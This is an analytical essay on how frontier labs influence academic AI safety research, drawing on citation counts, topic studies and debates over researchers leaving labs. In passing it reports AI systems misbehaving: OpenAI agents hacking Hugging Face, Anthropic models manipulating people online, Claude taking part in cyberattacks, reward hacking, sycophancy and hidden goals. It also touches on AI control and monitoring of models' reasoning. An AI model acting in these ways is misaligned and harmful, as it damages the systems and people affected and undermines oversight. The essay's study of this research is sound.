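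DeepMind's researchers agree that SAEs can be useful for exploring a model when nobody knows what to look for. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Google DeepMind published in December 2025, credits SAEs with helping to uncover a model's hidden goal and with revealing that models keep track of which people and places they know about. When researchers already know what they want to find, collecting examples of it and using a simpler method works better. The March 2025 experiment looked for a known target, harmful prompts, so it may have tested SAEs at something they are bad at. Researchers still dispute how well SAEs work for steering, and by June 2026 a new paper had answered AxBench by arguing that SAEs can beat simple methods.

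Anthropic also continued to work on SAEs. In its June *Circuits Updates* (2026), researchers in the company's fellowship programme presented a new type of SAE and described the method as a valuable tool. Academics looking to the labs for guidance would have found two different views of SAEs.

A more basic objection, to the reason for using SAEs at all, appeared in autumn 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition, including a famous neuron that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He says that this evidence had convinced him too. In the image model that contained this neuron, almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense. After ordinary improvements to the model's design, he reports, 99–100% of them were easy to interpret.

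*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also from Goodfire, makes a similar case for language models, reporting that their neurons are mostly inactive and can be described briefly. If Goodfire's researchers are right, academics who took up SAEs accepted both a lab's method and its mistaken belief that neurons are hard to interpret. It is too early to say whether others will confirm this.

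### Anthropic changes its priorities

The main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, which is what SAEs are for. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that over the past year the team had moved substantially towards work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

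One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read that reasoning may miss misbehaviour. Another is that Claude and other systems have taken part in real incidents, including cyberattacks on people and systems, and Anthropic wants to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

Academics have not had time to respond to this announcement, and the first large conference deadline that gives them a reasonable chance is NeurIPS in May 2027. Even then, the announcement's effect will be hard to separate from the effect of a similar one by Google DeepMind a year earlier. Google DeepMind had openly called on researchers in universities as well as companies to join its move towards practical problems.

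In May 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presented a rival to SAEs in which one language model describes another's internal activity in words and a third tries to rebuild the activity from the description. Subhash Kantamneni, who had led the MIT study of SAEs' failings, was by then at Anthropic. Anthropic released the training code and trained versions for popular open models. If academics leave SAEs for this method in 2027, it may be because the tool is free rather than because the labs' priorities changed.

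Academics who want to follow Lindsey's team will find it harder than it was in 2023. Back then they could replicate the first SAE experiments on a tiny model, but the new work concerns what happened inside Claude during particular incidents, and only Anthropic has access to Claude's internals.

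## Who sets the agenda for AI safety research?

No single group sets the agenda for AI safety research. Frontier labs write the most-cited papers, but most of the recent growth in safety papers came from researchers with no visible tie to a lab or to the main safety organisations and funders. Several of the labs' favourite subjects began in universities and non-profits.

Safety research is work meant to find, prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Researchers disagree about what it includes. Some count studies of racial bias in chatbots, while others count only work on powerful systems that escape human control.

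### Few papers, many citations

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities (Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford and the University of Washington). They collected 9,439 generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025, mostly about language models. They classed 1,178 of these as safety and reliability research, using keywords and then a language model.

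The researchers used fractional counting. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half of the paper and half of its citations. For all generative AI research, the totals were:

| Group | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five companies | 1,527 | 119,845 | 78 |
| Six universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |

In safety research alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities. The companies also devoted a slightly larger share of their papers to safety, 16% compared with 12% at the universities.

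The companies' true lead over these universities is larger, because the data leave out OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human ratings to follow instructions. That paper's roughly 13,000 citations would raise OpenAI's total of 17,709 by almost three-quarters, so a company's total mostly measures a few famous results.

Papers from the six elite universities probably get more citations than the average university's, so the companies' lead per paper would be larger against academia as a whole. But the totals leave out thousands of other universities, including every one outside the United States, so they cannot show that five companies outweigh academia.

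Strauss and colleagues conclude that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI now drive the field's research agenda, and they treat citations of the labs' papers as evidence. But researchers may cite InstructGPT, like PyTorch, because they use it rather than because it changed what they study.

### Which harms get little attention

The companies' safety research concentrates on alignment and on testing and evaluation. Strauss and colleagues wanted to know how much research dealt with the risks of AI products that people already use, so they searched the titles and abstracts for words linked to eight areas. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched. (These are shares of all generative AI papers, not of safety papers.)

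| Area | University papers | Company papers | University papers per company paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 4.0 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 3.2 |
| Effects on behaviour, such as persuasion | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 2.1 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Accuracy, such as hallucinations | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |
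| All generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 | 2.3 |

Misinformation and medicine account for the whole gap between companies and universities. The other six areas together make up a little over 3% of each group's papers. The companies published about twice as much on accuracy as the universities, relative to their output, which makes commercial sense because customers notice when a chatbot makes things up.

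All these counts are probably too low. The listed search terms for copyright include "copyright violations" but not "copyright infringement", and those for medicine are "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician". A paper about diagnosing patients could easily use none of them. Companies may also study a harm without publishing the results. Google DeepMind's public output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and Strauss and colleagues suggest the company may be holding research back for competitive reasons.

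The way safety papers were categorized exaggerates the companies' focus on alignment. Each paper could have only one category, and several well-cited papers on sycophancy (a chatbot's habit of flattering or agreeing with its user) were placed under alignment when they would have fit equally well under risks to users.

Academics did not fill the gap in testing either. Only about 15–35% of the papers on testing and evaluation dealt substantively with AI systems in use, and the share was similar for companies and universities. Academics may have copied the companies' approach, but they also lack the records of real conversations that this work needs.

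The peer-reviewed version, *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2026), uses the same papers but puts more weight on motives. According to its abstract, attention to problems such as bias has waned because commercial pressures and worries about human extinction took precedence. Those motives could explain the decline, but so could a change in which problems seem solvable, and counting papers by subject cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

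### Where the new safety papers came from

A broader 2026 count covers every paper accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019, whoever wrote it. A language model sorted all 55,794 papers into four classes based on their titles and abstracts. "Safety" here means work on misalignment and the risks of frontier models. Fairness is a separate class, and so is research on truthfulness and reliability.

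| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The count also covered the safety papers' ties to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, including the frontier labs. An author's employer or an acknowledgement could count as a tie. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a tie. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available full text had one, or 16%. The yearly total grew by 945 papers, about 800 of which had no listed tie.

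Nine papers are too few to set a reliable starting point, but the later data show the same decline. About 450 of the roughly 1,350 safety papers from before 2026, or one in three, had an author with a tie to these organisations. In 2026, about 150 of 950 did, or roughly one in six. The search missed an estimated 10% of authors' ties, far too few to explain the fall.

These figures show that labs and safety funders do not directly produce most safety research, but not how many outsiders took their subjects from the labs. A researcher with no listed tie could still be following the labs' agenda, because the search misses anyone who only read a lab's posts.

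Google DeepMind researchers appear on 107 papers, OpenAI researchers on 74 and Anthropic researchers on 51. Together, these make up at most a tenth of the total. Google DeepMind led 42 of its 107, so its staff more often joined or mentored a project that somebody else led. MATS, the mentoring programme that helped to spread sparse autoencoders, led 48.

Authors thank Open Philanthropy in 120 papers, more than Google DeepMind's staff co-wrote. They thank the next most common philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, in 10. If any organisation outside the labs has steered academic safety research with money, it is probably Open Philanthropy.

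But Open Philanthropy has had some ties to the labs. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its staff sometimes move to the companies. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes his own move. He had led a team that examined the beliefs about AI behind the funder's priorities, and then went to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude.

Interpretability is the largest subject over the whole period:

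| Subject | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Training models to be aligned | 457 | 20% |
| Robustness to adversarial attacks | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws) | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7% |
| Eleven other subjects | 267 | 11% |

A third of the papers are about attacks or defences. Adversarial robustness was already the largest subject from 2020 to 2022, when much of that field worked on fooling image classifiers. Some of the later growth may come from the same researchers applying their methods to the labs' chatbots, without necessarily adopting the labs' views about catastrophe.

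Much depends on what counts as "safety" research. A paper that explains why a medical image classifier made a mistake could fall under reliability, and a similar paper about a language model could fall under interpretability. Counting only conference papers also leaves out workshop papers, preprints and forum posts, where much safety research appears.

### Do safety and ethics researchers follow different agendas?

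The labs' choice of subjects would matter less to academics whose research community has its own subjects. Many researchers describe two such communities, "AI safety", focused on loss of control, deception and catastrophe, and "AI ethics", focused on bias, accountability and current harm to people.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure the division between safety and ethics research. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then checked the matches with a language model. That left 6,442 papers, split almost evenly between safety and ethics, with about 9% using keywords from both. They report that 83.1% of collaborations among authors with at least two papers were within safety or within ethics.

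The paper describes these as collaborations between people who work only on safety and people who work only on ethics, but its own definitions rule that out. A purely safety researcher has written only purely safety papers, so she cannot have co-written anything with a purely ethics researcher. Any link between the camps must involve someone who does both. Such people were 51% of the authors in the network, and the published percentages fit together exactly if the calculation assigned each of them to one camp or the other.

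The method also tends to give co-authors the same label. If two people write a paper about jailbreaks together, the paper moves both of them towards "safety", so working together makes them look more alike. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels among authors, but shuffling removes this effect from the comparison data, so the check doesn't correct for it.

Their evidence that a few people connect the two camps is weak as well. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety to ethics. With shuffled labels, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this dependence is normal for a network with a few very well-connected people.

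*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the content of 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with that of 1,780 safety papers. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas.

They classed 95.4% of the papers as "disengaged". The remaining 163 papers fell into three groups:

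- 72 mentioned both fields' concerns without much engagement.
- 59 tried to bridge the two fields.
- 32 attacked the other field's basic approach.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the disagreement, but a low score shows only that a paper did not deal with it. A researcher studying bias in mortgage decisions has no particular reason to discuss whether an AI might resist being switched off. The scores are also somewhat subjective. When the two researchers first scored a sample themselves, agreement was modest (0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons for its scores and changed some of their own.

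The subjects covered are better evidence for two agendas. Only the ethics papers covered facial recognition, racial disparities or people's ability to contest an automated decision, while only the safety papers covered backdoor attacks, most methods for looking inside a model, or monitoring a model's written reasoning. Both fields studied benchmarks, governance and explanations of a model's decisions.

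They also shared an interest in teaching AI systems human values, which was their most direct overlap. About a quarter of the bridging papers and three-eighths of the confrontational ones dealt with learning from human preferences, the approach behind InstructGPT, compared with a tenth of the disengaged papers. Bridging papers typically use the method to study whose values a system should follow, while confrontational papers typically express doubt that anyone can combine conflicting values into a single target. Ethics researchers therefore engaged with the method too, but often to criticise it.

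The samples may make the safety community look closer to the labs than it is. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh drew their safety papers partly from the publications of 35 research groups and well-known individuals, because safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. Academics with no link to them were less likely to be included.

### Who writes the lists of problems

A research agenda is the most direct form of lab messaging, because its authors openly tell others what to work on. The best known in safety is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, from June 2016. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané were at Google, John Schulman was at OpenAI, and Jacob Steinhardt and Paul Christiano were at Stanford and Berkeley. They named five problems, with a cleaning robot as their running example:

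1. Avoiding side effects, such as knocking over a vase on the way to the dirt.
2. Avoiding reward hacking, such as covering up a mess so that the robot cannot see it.
3. Scalable oversight, or supervising the robot when people have little time to check its work.
4. Safe exploration, such as not trying a wet mop on an electrical socket.
5. Robustness to conditions that differ from training, such as a factory floor instead of an office.

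Companies and universities produced this list together, and some of the worries behind it were older. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, at Oxford, had already written about uncontrollable AI, as had Eliezer Yudkowsky at a small non-profit. Strauss and colleagues argue that this way of thinking spread from companies to academia through centres such as the one Stuart Russell led at Berkeley. But Russell's centre opened in 2016, five years before Anthropic was founded, so ideas also spread from academia to the labs.

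OpenAI's *Requests for Research*, which began in 2016, listed general AI problems rather than safety problems. A second list in January 2018 suggested seven projects, including a multiplayer version of the video game Snake and a Transformer that needs less computation to relate words to one another. OpenAI said the first list had led to several papers and that working on the problems was a good way to get a job there. This is some evidence that researchers took up the suggestions, but it is limited and comes from the company itself. A team led from Switzerland published a well-known version of the more efficient Transformer in 2020, but anyone paying to run large Transformers already had a reason to want one.

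Anthropic's 2025 recommendations covered interpretability, oversight, resistance to jailbreaks, ways to test models' abilities and alignment, and "AI control", which aims to keep a system from doing damage even if it is misaligned. Researchers at Redwood Research, a non-profit, had set out the control approach in 2023, so Anthropic was promoting an outside group's idea.

Governments and philanthropists now write agendas too. In May 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published one that covered control and alignment, as well as criminal misuse and AI's ability to manipulate people. The Singapore Consensus, from the same month, came out of a meeting of more than 100 researchers from 11 countries, including staff from several labs. It divided safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after their release. Schmidt Sciences, Eric and Wendy Schmidt's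 foundation, published an agenda for 2026 with a call for proposals.

| Agenda | Who wrote it | Main subjects | Evidence of uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, 2016 | Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley researchers | The five problems above | Later researchers used it to define the field |
| OpenAI's *Requests for Research*, 2016 and 2018 | OpenAI | General machine learning | "Several papers", according to OpenAI |
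| Anthropic's recommendations, 2025 | Anthropic's alignment team | Testing, interpretability, control, oversight | No published count |
| UK AI Security Institute's agenda, 2025 | A government body | Misuse, manipulation, control, alignment | No published count |
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | Academics, officials and lab staff | Risk assessment, trustworthy design, control after release | No published count |
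| Schmidt Sciences' agenda, 2026 | A philanthropic funder | Predicting misalignment, better measurement, overseeing very capable AI | Too recent |

The 2016 list has influenced how people measure the field, which makes its effect on research harder to judge. Roytburg and Miller chose their safety keywords by reading surveys organised around the list's five problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used the list to help decide whose publications to include. If a later study selects safety researchers this way, it could easily find them working on the 2016 problems for that reason alone.

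A fairer test would use a subject that was rare before an agenda promoted it. AI control is a good candidate. Anthropic recommended it months before the September 2025 deadline for ICLR 2026 and a year before the deadline for ICML 2026. The conference count includes only 9 papers on control across all years, or 62 with the separate but overlapping category of monitoring. That is under 3% of safety papers. Researchers may be publishing this work elsewhere, but the recommendation did not lead to many papers at the main conferences.

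Interpretability, by contrast, was not one of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), but it has been the largest safety subject since 2023. Olah, who co-wrote the paper, became interpretability's best-known advocate, first at Google and OpenAI and later at Anthropic, which he co-founded. Free tools, trained models and years of striking demonstrations probably did more to advance the subject than any list of research problems.

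The same people often influence several of these agendas. Amodei went on to lead Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, the UK institute's chief scientist, had previously worked on alignment at OpenAI and then DeepMind. The British agenda was therefore shaped partly by ideas from inside the labs, and Anthropic's partly by ideas from outside any company.

### The case for letting labs lead

The labs have the newest models and monitor how those models behave, so they can discover dangers that outsiders would miss. In 2026, for example, hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic models manipulated people on the internet. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) cites both incidents. An academic typing questions into a public chatbot could not have found either problem. On this view, academics who follow the labs are following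 the best available evidence.

But outsiders can also study such incidents if they get access to the models and records. METR, for example, investigated the Hugging Face attack. A researcher could get this access from a company without working there or adopting its priorities.

Some critics suspect that the labs' warnings about catastrophe are a marketing trick or a distraction from everyday harms. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers that the companies' leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and 72% thought safety research should have a higher priority.

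The survey shows that many academics share the labs' concern, but it does not show where that concern came from. In earlier rounds, the share of respondents who wanted safety to get more priority was 49% in 2016 and had already reached 69% by the summer of 2022, so most of the rise came before ChatGPT and before the labs' safety warnings became front-page news. But the labs were already publishing about safety in those years, so the timing does not rule out their influence.

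Even if AI labs are sincerely concerned about extinction, their research priorities are still open to dispute, because some safety research also helps them sell products. For example, researchers developed learning from human ratings partly for safety, but it also made language models pleasant enough to sell as chatbots. A company has both a safety reason and a commercial reason to fund research like that, but only a safety reason to fund research on whether its product makes people lonely.

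### The case that labs neglect their own products

Strauss and colleagues argue that the companies with the best data on harm have the least reason to publish it. Their records could reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation, which plaintiffs could use as evidence in court. Plaintiffs have already accused Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented personalities, in lawsuits over addictive design and encouraging teenagers to harm themselves. In Strauss and colleagues' sample, no paper on AI's effects on behaviour dealt with addiction or relationships between people and chatbots.

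Critics also object to what companies choose to study. Anthropic built a privacy-preserving tool called Clio to study how people use Claude, but it covered the company's own app and not the businesses that build products on Claude. Companies' reports of abuse of their models mostly describe criminals, not ordinary customers whose pursuit of profit could do similar damage.

Some of the labs' published research addresses their products' flaws. Anthropic researchers published a widely cited paper on sycophancy in 2023, showing that people's ratings can reward a model for agreeing with them. Google DeepMind researchers have studied AI's effects on society and tested how persuasive models are. Critics have a stronger case that companies do too little of this work than that they ignore the subject. Universities, which have no product to protect, also published very little on most of these harms.

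To fix this, Strauss and colleagues propose that companies share records from AI systems in use, giving more detail to people who accept more obligations. Academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would get more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. Companies would get some legal protection for sharing. The scheme would let academics choose their questions, but companies would probably still decide which events to record.

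### Should safety researchers leave the labs?

In October 2026 the debate shifted from what safety researchers should study to where they should work. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning at the University of Montreal, published an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), to researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work. He writes that safety efforts inside the labs are not slowing a dangerous race enough, and that they sometimes conflict with the companies' main aim of making the next model easier to ship.

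Bengio grants that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that the public lacks. He also admits that he spent years playing down colleagues' warnings because he wanted to keep doing the work he loved, until ChatGPT changed his mind. He has a stake in the outcome, too. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he tells readers it needs time and "people like you". Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it.

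Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR because he thought competition was pushing every frontier company to underinvest in safety. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an undated essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a lab's safety staff may never have to work on making models more capable, but that most of their work "enables or excuses" further scaling and does not address the hard problems.

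Three weeks after Bengio's letter, *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) argued against the general view that concerned staff should quit. SURA is his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Alexander would prefer a global pause in AI development, but wants a backup plan in case governments cannot agree on one. Under that plan, the companies that take alignment seriously would build a lead over the others, then use it for alignment research at the last safe moment. Two such companies with a six-month lead would have six months to study AI just short of superintelligence. They would need good alignment teams for this, and mass resignations would leave them without any.

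Alexander's plan gives the most important part of the safety agenda to the labs, since nobody else would have those systems. It also depends on the leading companies stopping to do the research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agrees that it is sensible to prepare in case a pause fails. But he thinks people who quit and explain why may improve the chances of both plans, and that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue.

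In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, objects more bluntly that Alexander's backup plan amounts to the same thing as an openly nationalistic race for AI. In both cases, people who consider themselves the good guys speed up to be ahead of the bad guys.

The most practical defence of staying came from *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (Halberstadt, 2026), a short forum post that attracted little attention. Halberstadt argues that labs have plenty of talented applicants, so if someone turns down an alignment job, it will go to somebody equally skilled who doesn't care about extinction. He thinks a worried researcher should take the job and work on methods that might still help with superintelligence, instead of "papering over the cracks" in current models.

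If Halberstadt is right about the replacements, a lab loses no skill when a researcher leaves, while LawZero or a university gains some. His case for staying therefore depends on how freely alignment staff can choose what they study. If they have a lot of freedom, a worried researcher could move the lab's agenda towards harder problems, and academics who follow the lab might do the same. If managers choose the subjects, her concern would make little difference to the research. Halberstadt suggests that people announce in advance what would make them resign, which would give them at least some bargaining power over those choices.

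## How much of the change did lab messaging cause?

No reliable estimate exists of how much of the change lab messaging caused, because a message usually arrives with a real discovery, a usable product or money. The studies best designed to separate these causes mostly measure related things, such as the release of a free model or a job at a company, rather than messaging itself. They suggest that tools can change what researchers study without any message, and that attention alone may also have an effect.

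### A comparison group, and how it can fail

Here is a made-up example. A lab publishes a post about topic A, and over the next three years the topic's share of conference papers rises from 2% to 8%. Topic B, a similar subject that no lab promoted, rises from 2% to 5%. If topic B shows how topic A would have grown without the post, the estimated effect is:

(8 − 2) − (5 − 2) = 3 percentage points

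Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It removes the effect of anything that increases both topics equally, but it assumes that the two would have grown by the same amount without the post and that the post did not affect topic B.

If each paper has one topic, topic shares add up to 100%, so any share that topic A gains must come from other topics. Perhaps both topics would have reached 6.5% without the post, and the post then moved 1.5 points from B to A. The shares would still be 8% and 5%, but the true effect would be 1.5 points, half the estimate. A topic very similar to A is otherwise the best comparison, but it is also the most likely to lose researchers to A.

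*Drift Inspector* (2026) presents software that groups papers by the contributions they claim, and applies it to 4,488 papers from the EMNLP conference. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of work on models that handle images as well as text rose by 9.1 percentage points, while the share on parsing (the analysis of sentence structure) fell by 4.9 points, to almost zero. Using parsing as the comparison group would add its loss to the image-and-text gain, giving an estimated effect of 14 points, which is more than the image-and-text work gained in total. Some of the remaining parsing work had also spread into neighbouring groups, so parsing's measured loss overstates how many people stopped working on it.

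Labs may also promote topics that are already growing. In the example, topic A might have gone from 0% to 1% to 2% in the two years before the post, while topic B stayed at 2%. If topic A kept gaining one point a year on topic B, the whole 3-point gap would have appeared without the post. Researchers can look for such a trend in earlier years, but they cannot check whether the lab published the post because it had seen unpublished results that were about to make the topic popular.

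The choice of start date can create a false effect. Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) found that researchers post more preprints after they start using language models. They set each researcher's start date as the first month a detector flagged one of that researcher's abstracts as AI-assisted. *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2026) found the same increase with random flags, and with data from before ChatGPT.

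This happens because a month without a flag is more likely to be one with few papers. Suppose a researcher writes either no papers or two each month, with equal odds, and a detector flags half of all papers at random. She averages one paper a month throughout, but only 0.4 in the months before her first flag, because two papers would probably have set off the detector. Her output therefore seems to more than double once she is counted as an AI user, even though her actual rate hasn't changed.

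A study that dated an academic's exposure to a lab from her first citation of it could have a similar problem. If her topics vary at random, she will tend to cite the lab in whichever of her papers happens to be closest to its work, and she will seem to have moved towards it. The same problem weakens Shvadron's finding that academics' papers are closer to a company's paper when they cite it.

### Do new methods drive topics?

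Pramanick, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Analysis of Paradigm Shifts in NLP Research*, tried to find out why research tasks grow or decline. They used software to extract the tasks, methods, datasets and evaluation metrics from 55,366 papers on language processing, published between 1979 and 2022. For each of 16 tasks, such as translation, they calculated how fast its share of papers changed:

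change in task = (share at the end − share at the start) ÷ number of years

They then calculated how much each method, dataset, metric or related task had changed in papers about that task. For a method, the formula is:

change in method = |mentions at the end − mentions at the start| ÷ mentions of all methods in both years

If sentences about translation mentioned Transformers 100 times in the first year and 500 times in the last, and mentioned all methods 2,000 times in those two years, the change for Transformers would be 0.2.

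Pramanick and colleagues used an algorithm to infer from statistical patterns which changes caused which. They concluded that changes in methods, datasets, metrics and related tasks all directly affect how much a task grows. For 2018–2022, they name Transformers as the main cause of change in translation research, and pretrained language models as the main cause in question answering and summarization.

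This fits the idea that academics followed methods that worked, but it is weak evidence for it. The estimated effects on translation are 0.2515 for Transformers, 0.2507 for a metric called METEOR, 0.2503 for the related task of language generation and 0.2470 for a popular dataset. They differ by less than 2%, which is little basis for naming a main cause. The formula also doesn't account for the direction of change, so a method that disappears counts as much as one that takes over. Because both changes cover the same years, their timing cannot show which came first.

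The study also leaves out authors' employers and funding. Google researchers introduced the Transformer, and if Google's reputation helped it spread, that influence would be counted in this analysis as an effect of the method. Pramanick and colleagues checked that their results survived random noise in the data, but that check doesn't rule out a systematic influence such as a company's reputation.

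*Identifying Causal Influences on Publication Trends and Behavior* (2021) adjusts for authors' characteristics, including the length of their careers, how much they publish and their place in the network of co-authors. These stand in for things that are hard to measure, such as reputation. A study of messaging would need a similar adjustment, but these characteristics don't show whether a researcher reads lab messaging such as Anthropic's blog.

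### The same researcher with and without a company

In *I, Google*, Yue (2023) identified 3,965 AI researchers who had held posts at a university and a company at the same time. For each researcher, he compared papers from the same year that had more company involvement with those that had less, adjusting for the university and the co-authors' experience.

At top AI conferences, papers with company involvement averaged 115 citations, about 200% more than the average of 38 for other papers. When Yue compared papers by the same researcher, the gap was only 12% to 44%, depending on the statistical model. He attributes most of the original gap to companies employing stronger researchers. A study that compared lab-inspired papers with other papers could be just as misleading if it ignored who wrote them.

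Yue writes in the abstract that company involvement "leads to" up to 44% more citations, but later describes the result as a conditional correlation. Papers with company involvement might be cited more because researchers save their most promising ideas for company teams, which have more data and computing power. Yue partly tested this by keeping only papers with at least one previous collaborator, since those projects are less likely to begin with a search for the right team. On one of his measures, the advantage fell only slightly, from 12.5% to 10.8%.

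The papers' subjects are more relevant here than their citations. Papers with only company affiliations were 53% less likely to be classed as medicine than papers with only university affiliations, and 74% less likely to be classed as biochemistry. They were more likely to be classed as computer science or engineering.

Yue's explanation is that companies provide resources but restrict the choice of project. Suppose a researcher has one idea with a scientific value of 10 and another with a scientific value of 8 that is more useful to the company. She would choose the first at her university and the second at the company. But if the company's data and engineers made the result of the second 1.5 times as good, its value would be 12, and she would get more citations for a project she would not have chosen at her university.

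A researcher who works for both a university and a company could be dividing her projects between them without changing what she studies overall. In 2018 Joelle Pineau, who worked at both McGill University and Facebook, wrote about reinforcement learning with colleagues from industry, and about cancer treatment in mice and a smart wheelchair with university colleagues. She might have written all of these papers even if she had never joined Facebook. The researchers in Yue's study also had company colleagues and resources, whereas most academics are exposed only to the labs' messaging.

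*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* reports that researchers who moved from universities to industry tended to do less novel and less influential work afterwards. Yue found what looks like the opposite, but among researchers who kept their university posts. The people who left were also especially highly cited, and anyone hired at a peak is likely to do less well later, wherever they work.

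### Tools without messages, and messages without tools

On 24 February 2023 Meta made a language model called LLaMA available to researchers. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) compared the activity of about 6,400 language model researchers on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, with that of about 4,800 people who had worked on popular software unrelated to AI. The researchers' activity rose by an estimated 40–140% after the release.

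Programmers outside AI are a poor guide to what AI researchers would have done without LLaMA. When LLaMA came out, ChatGPT was less than three months old, and the researchers' activity was already rising somewhat faster than the programmers'. GPT-4 followed 18 days later. When Habibi used only data from before GPT-4, the increase was smaller but still substantial.

Habibi's method of choosing researchers may also be a problem, because all of them had contributed code to papers about language models. If some of those papers came out after LLaMA, the researchers who worked on them were bound to be busy in 2023 whatever Meta did. However, Habibi got similar results with other ways of identifying researchers.

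The study measures how much code people wrote, not whether they changed research topics. But the increase in public code came mainly from academics, with no notable change among industry researchers. That makes sense if a free model is most useful to people who can't train their own.

Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories*, looked at whether a new tool changed what researchers studied. In 2010 Microsoft launched Kinect, a motion-sensing accessory for its Xbox games console. Hackers soon got it to work with ordinary computers, which gave researchers a cheap way to track movement. Computer scientists and electrical engineers then produced more work and moved further from their earlier topics, especially those who had not studied motion sensing. Microsoft was selling a games accessory rather than promoting a research topic, so a tool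 evidently can redirect academics with little or no messaging.

Scientific prizes are closer to the opposite case, since a prize draws attention to a topic but doesn't usually give researchers a new tool. *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2021) matched each prizewinning topic with five others from the same discipline that had grown at similar rates for ten years. Ten years after the prize, the prizewinning topics had about 40% more papers and 37% more new entrants than the matched topics. Among topics with grants from the US National Institutes of Health, funding did not explain the difference.

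Jin and colleagues do not present this as proof that prizes cause growth. Juries may be good at spotting topics that are about to grow quickly, and the matched topics may have lost researchers to the prizewinning ones. If that loss cut each matched topic from 110 papers to 100, an apparent 40% effect would really be 27%. The study also counted every topic on which a winner had published at least ten papers, so the prize was probably not awarded for many of the "prizewinning" topics. A prize is also a judgement by other scientists, which may carry more weight than a lab's praise for its own research.

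A newspaper strike offers cleaner evidence about the effect of publicity. The UCSD sociologist David Phillips and his colleagues found that *New England Journal of Medicine* papers covered by *The New York Times* received about 73% more citations in their first year than similar papers without coverage, according to a 1991 press release from the university. During a 12-week strike in 1978, the newspaper prepared an edition that it never sold, and papers covered in that edition got no extra citations. The extra citations therefore seem to come from people reading the coverage, not from journalists picking the most important papers. The study measured citations to medical papers rather than choice of subject, but it is rare evidence of an effect from publicity alone.

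### The rival explanations

There are at least five other explanations for the growth of topics that labs promoted, and each predicts something that messaging does not.

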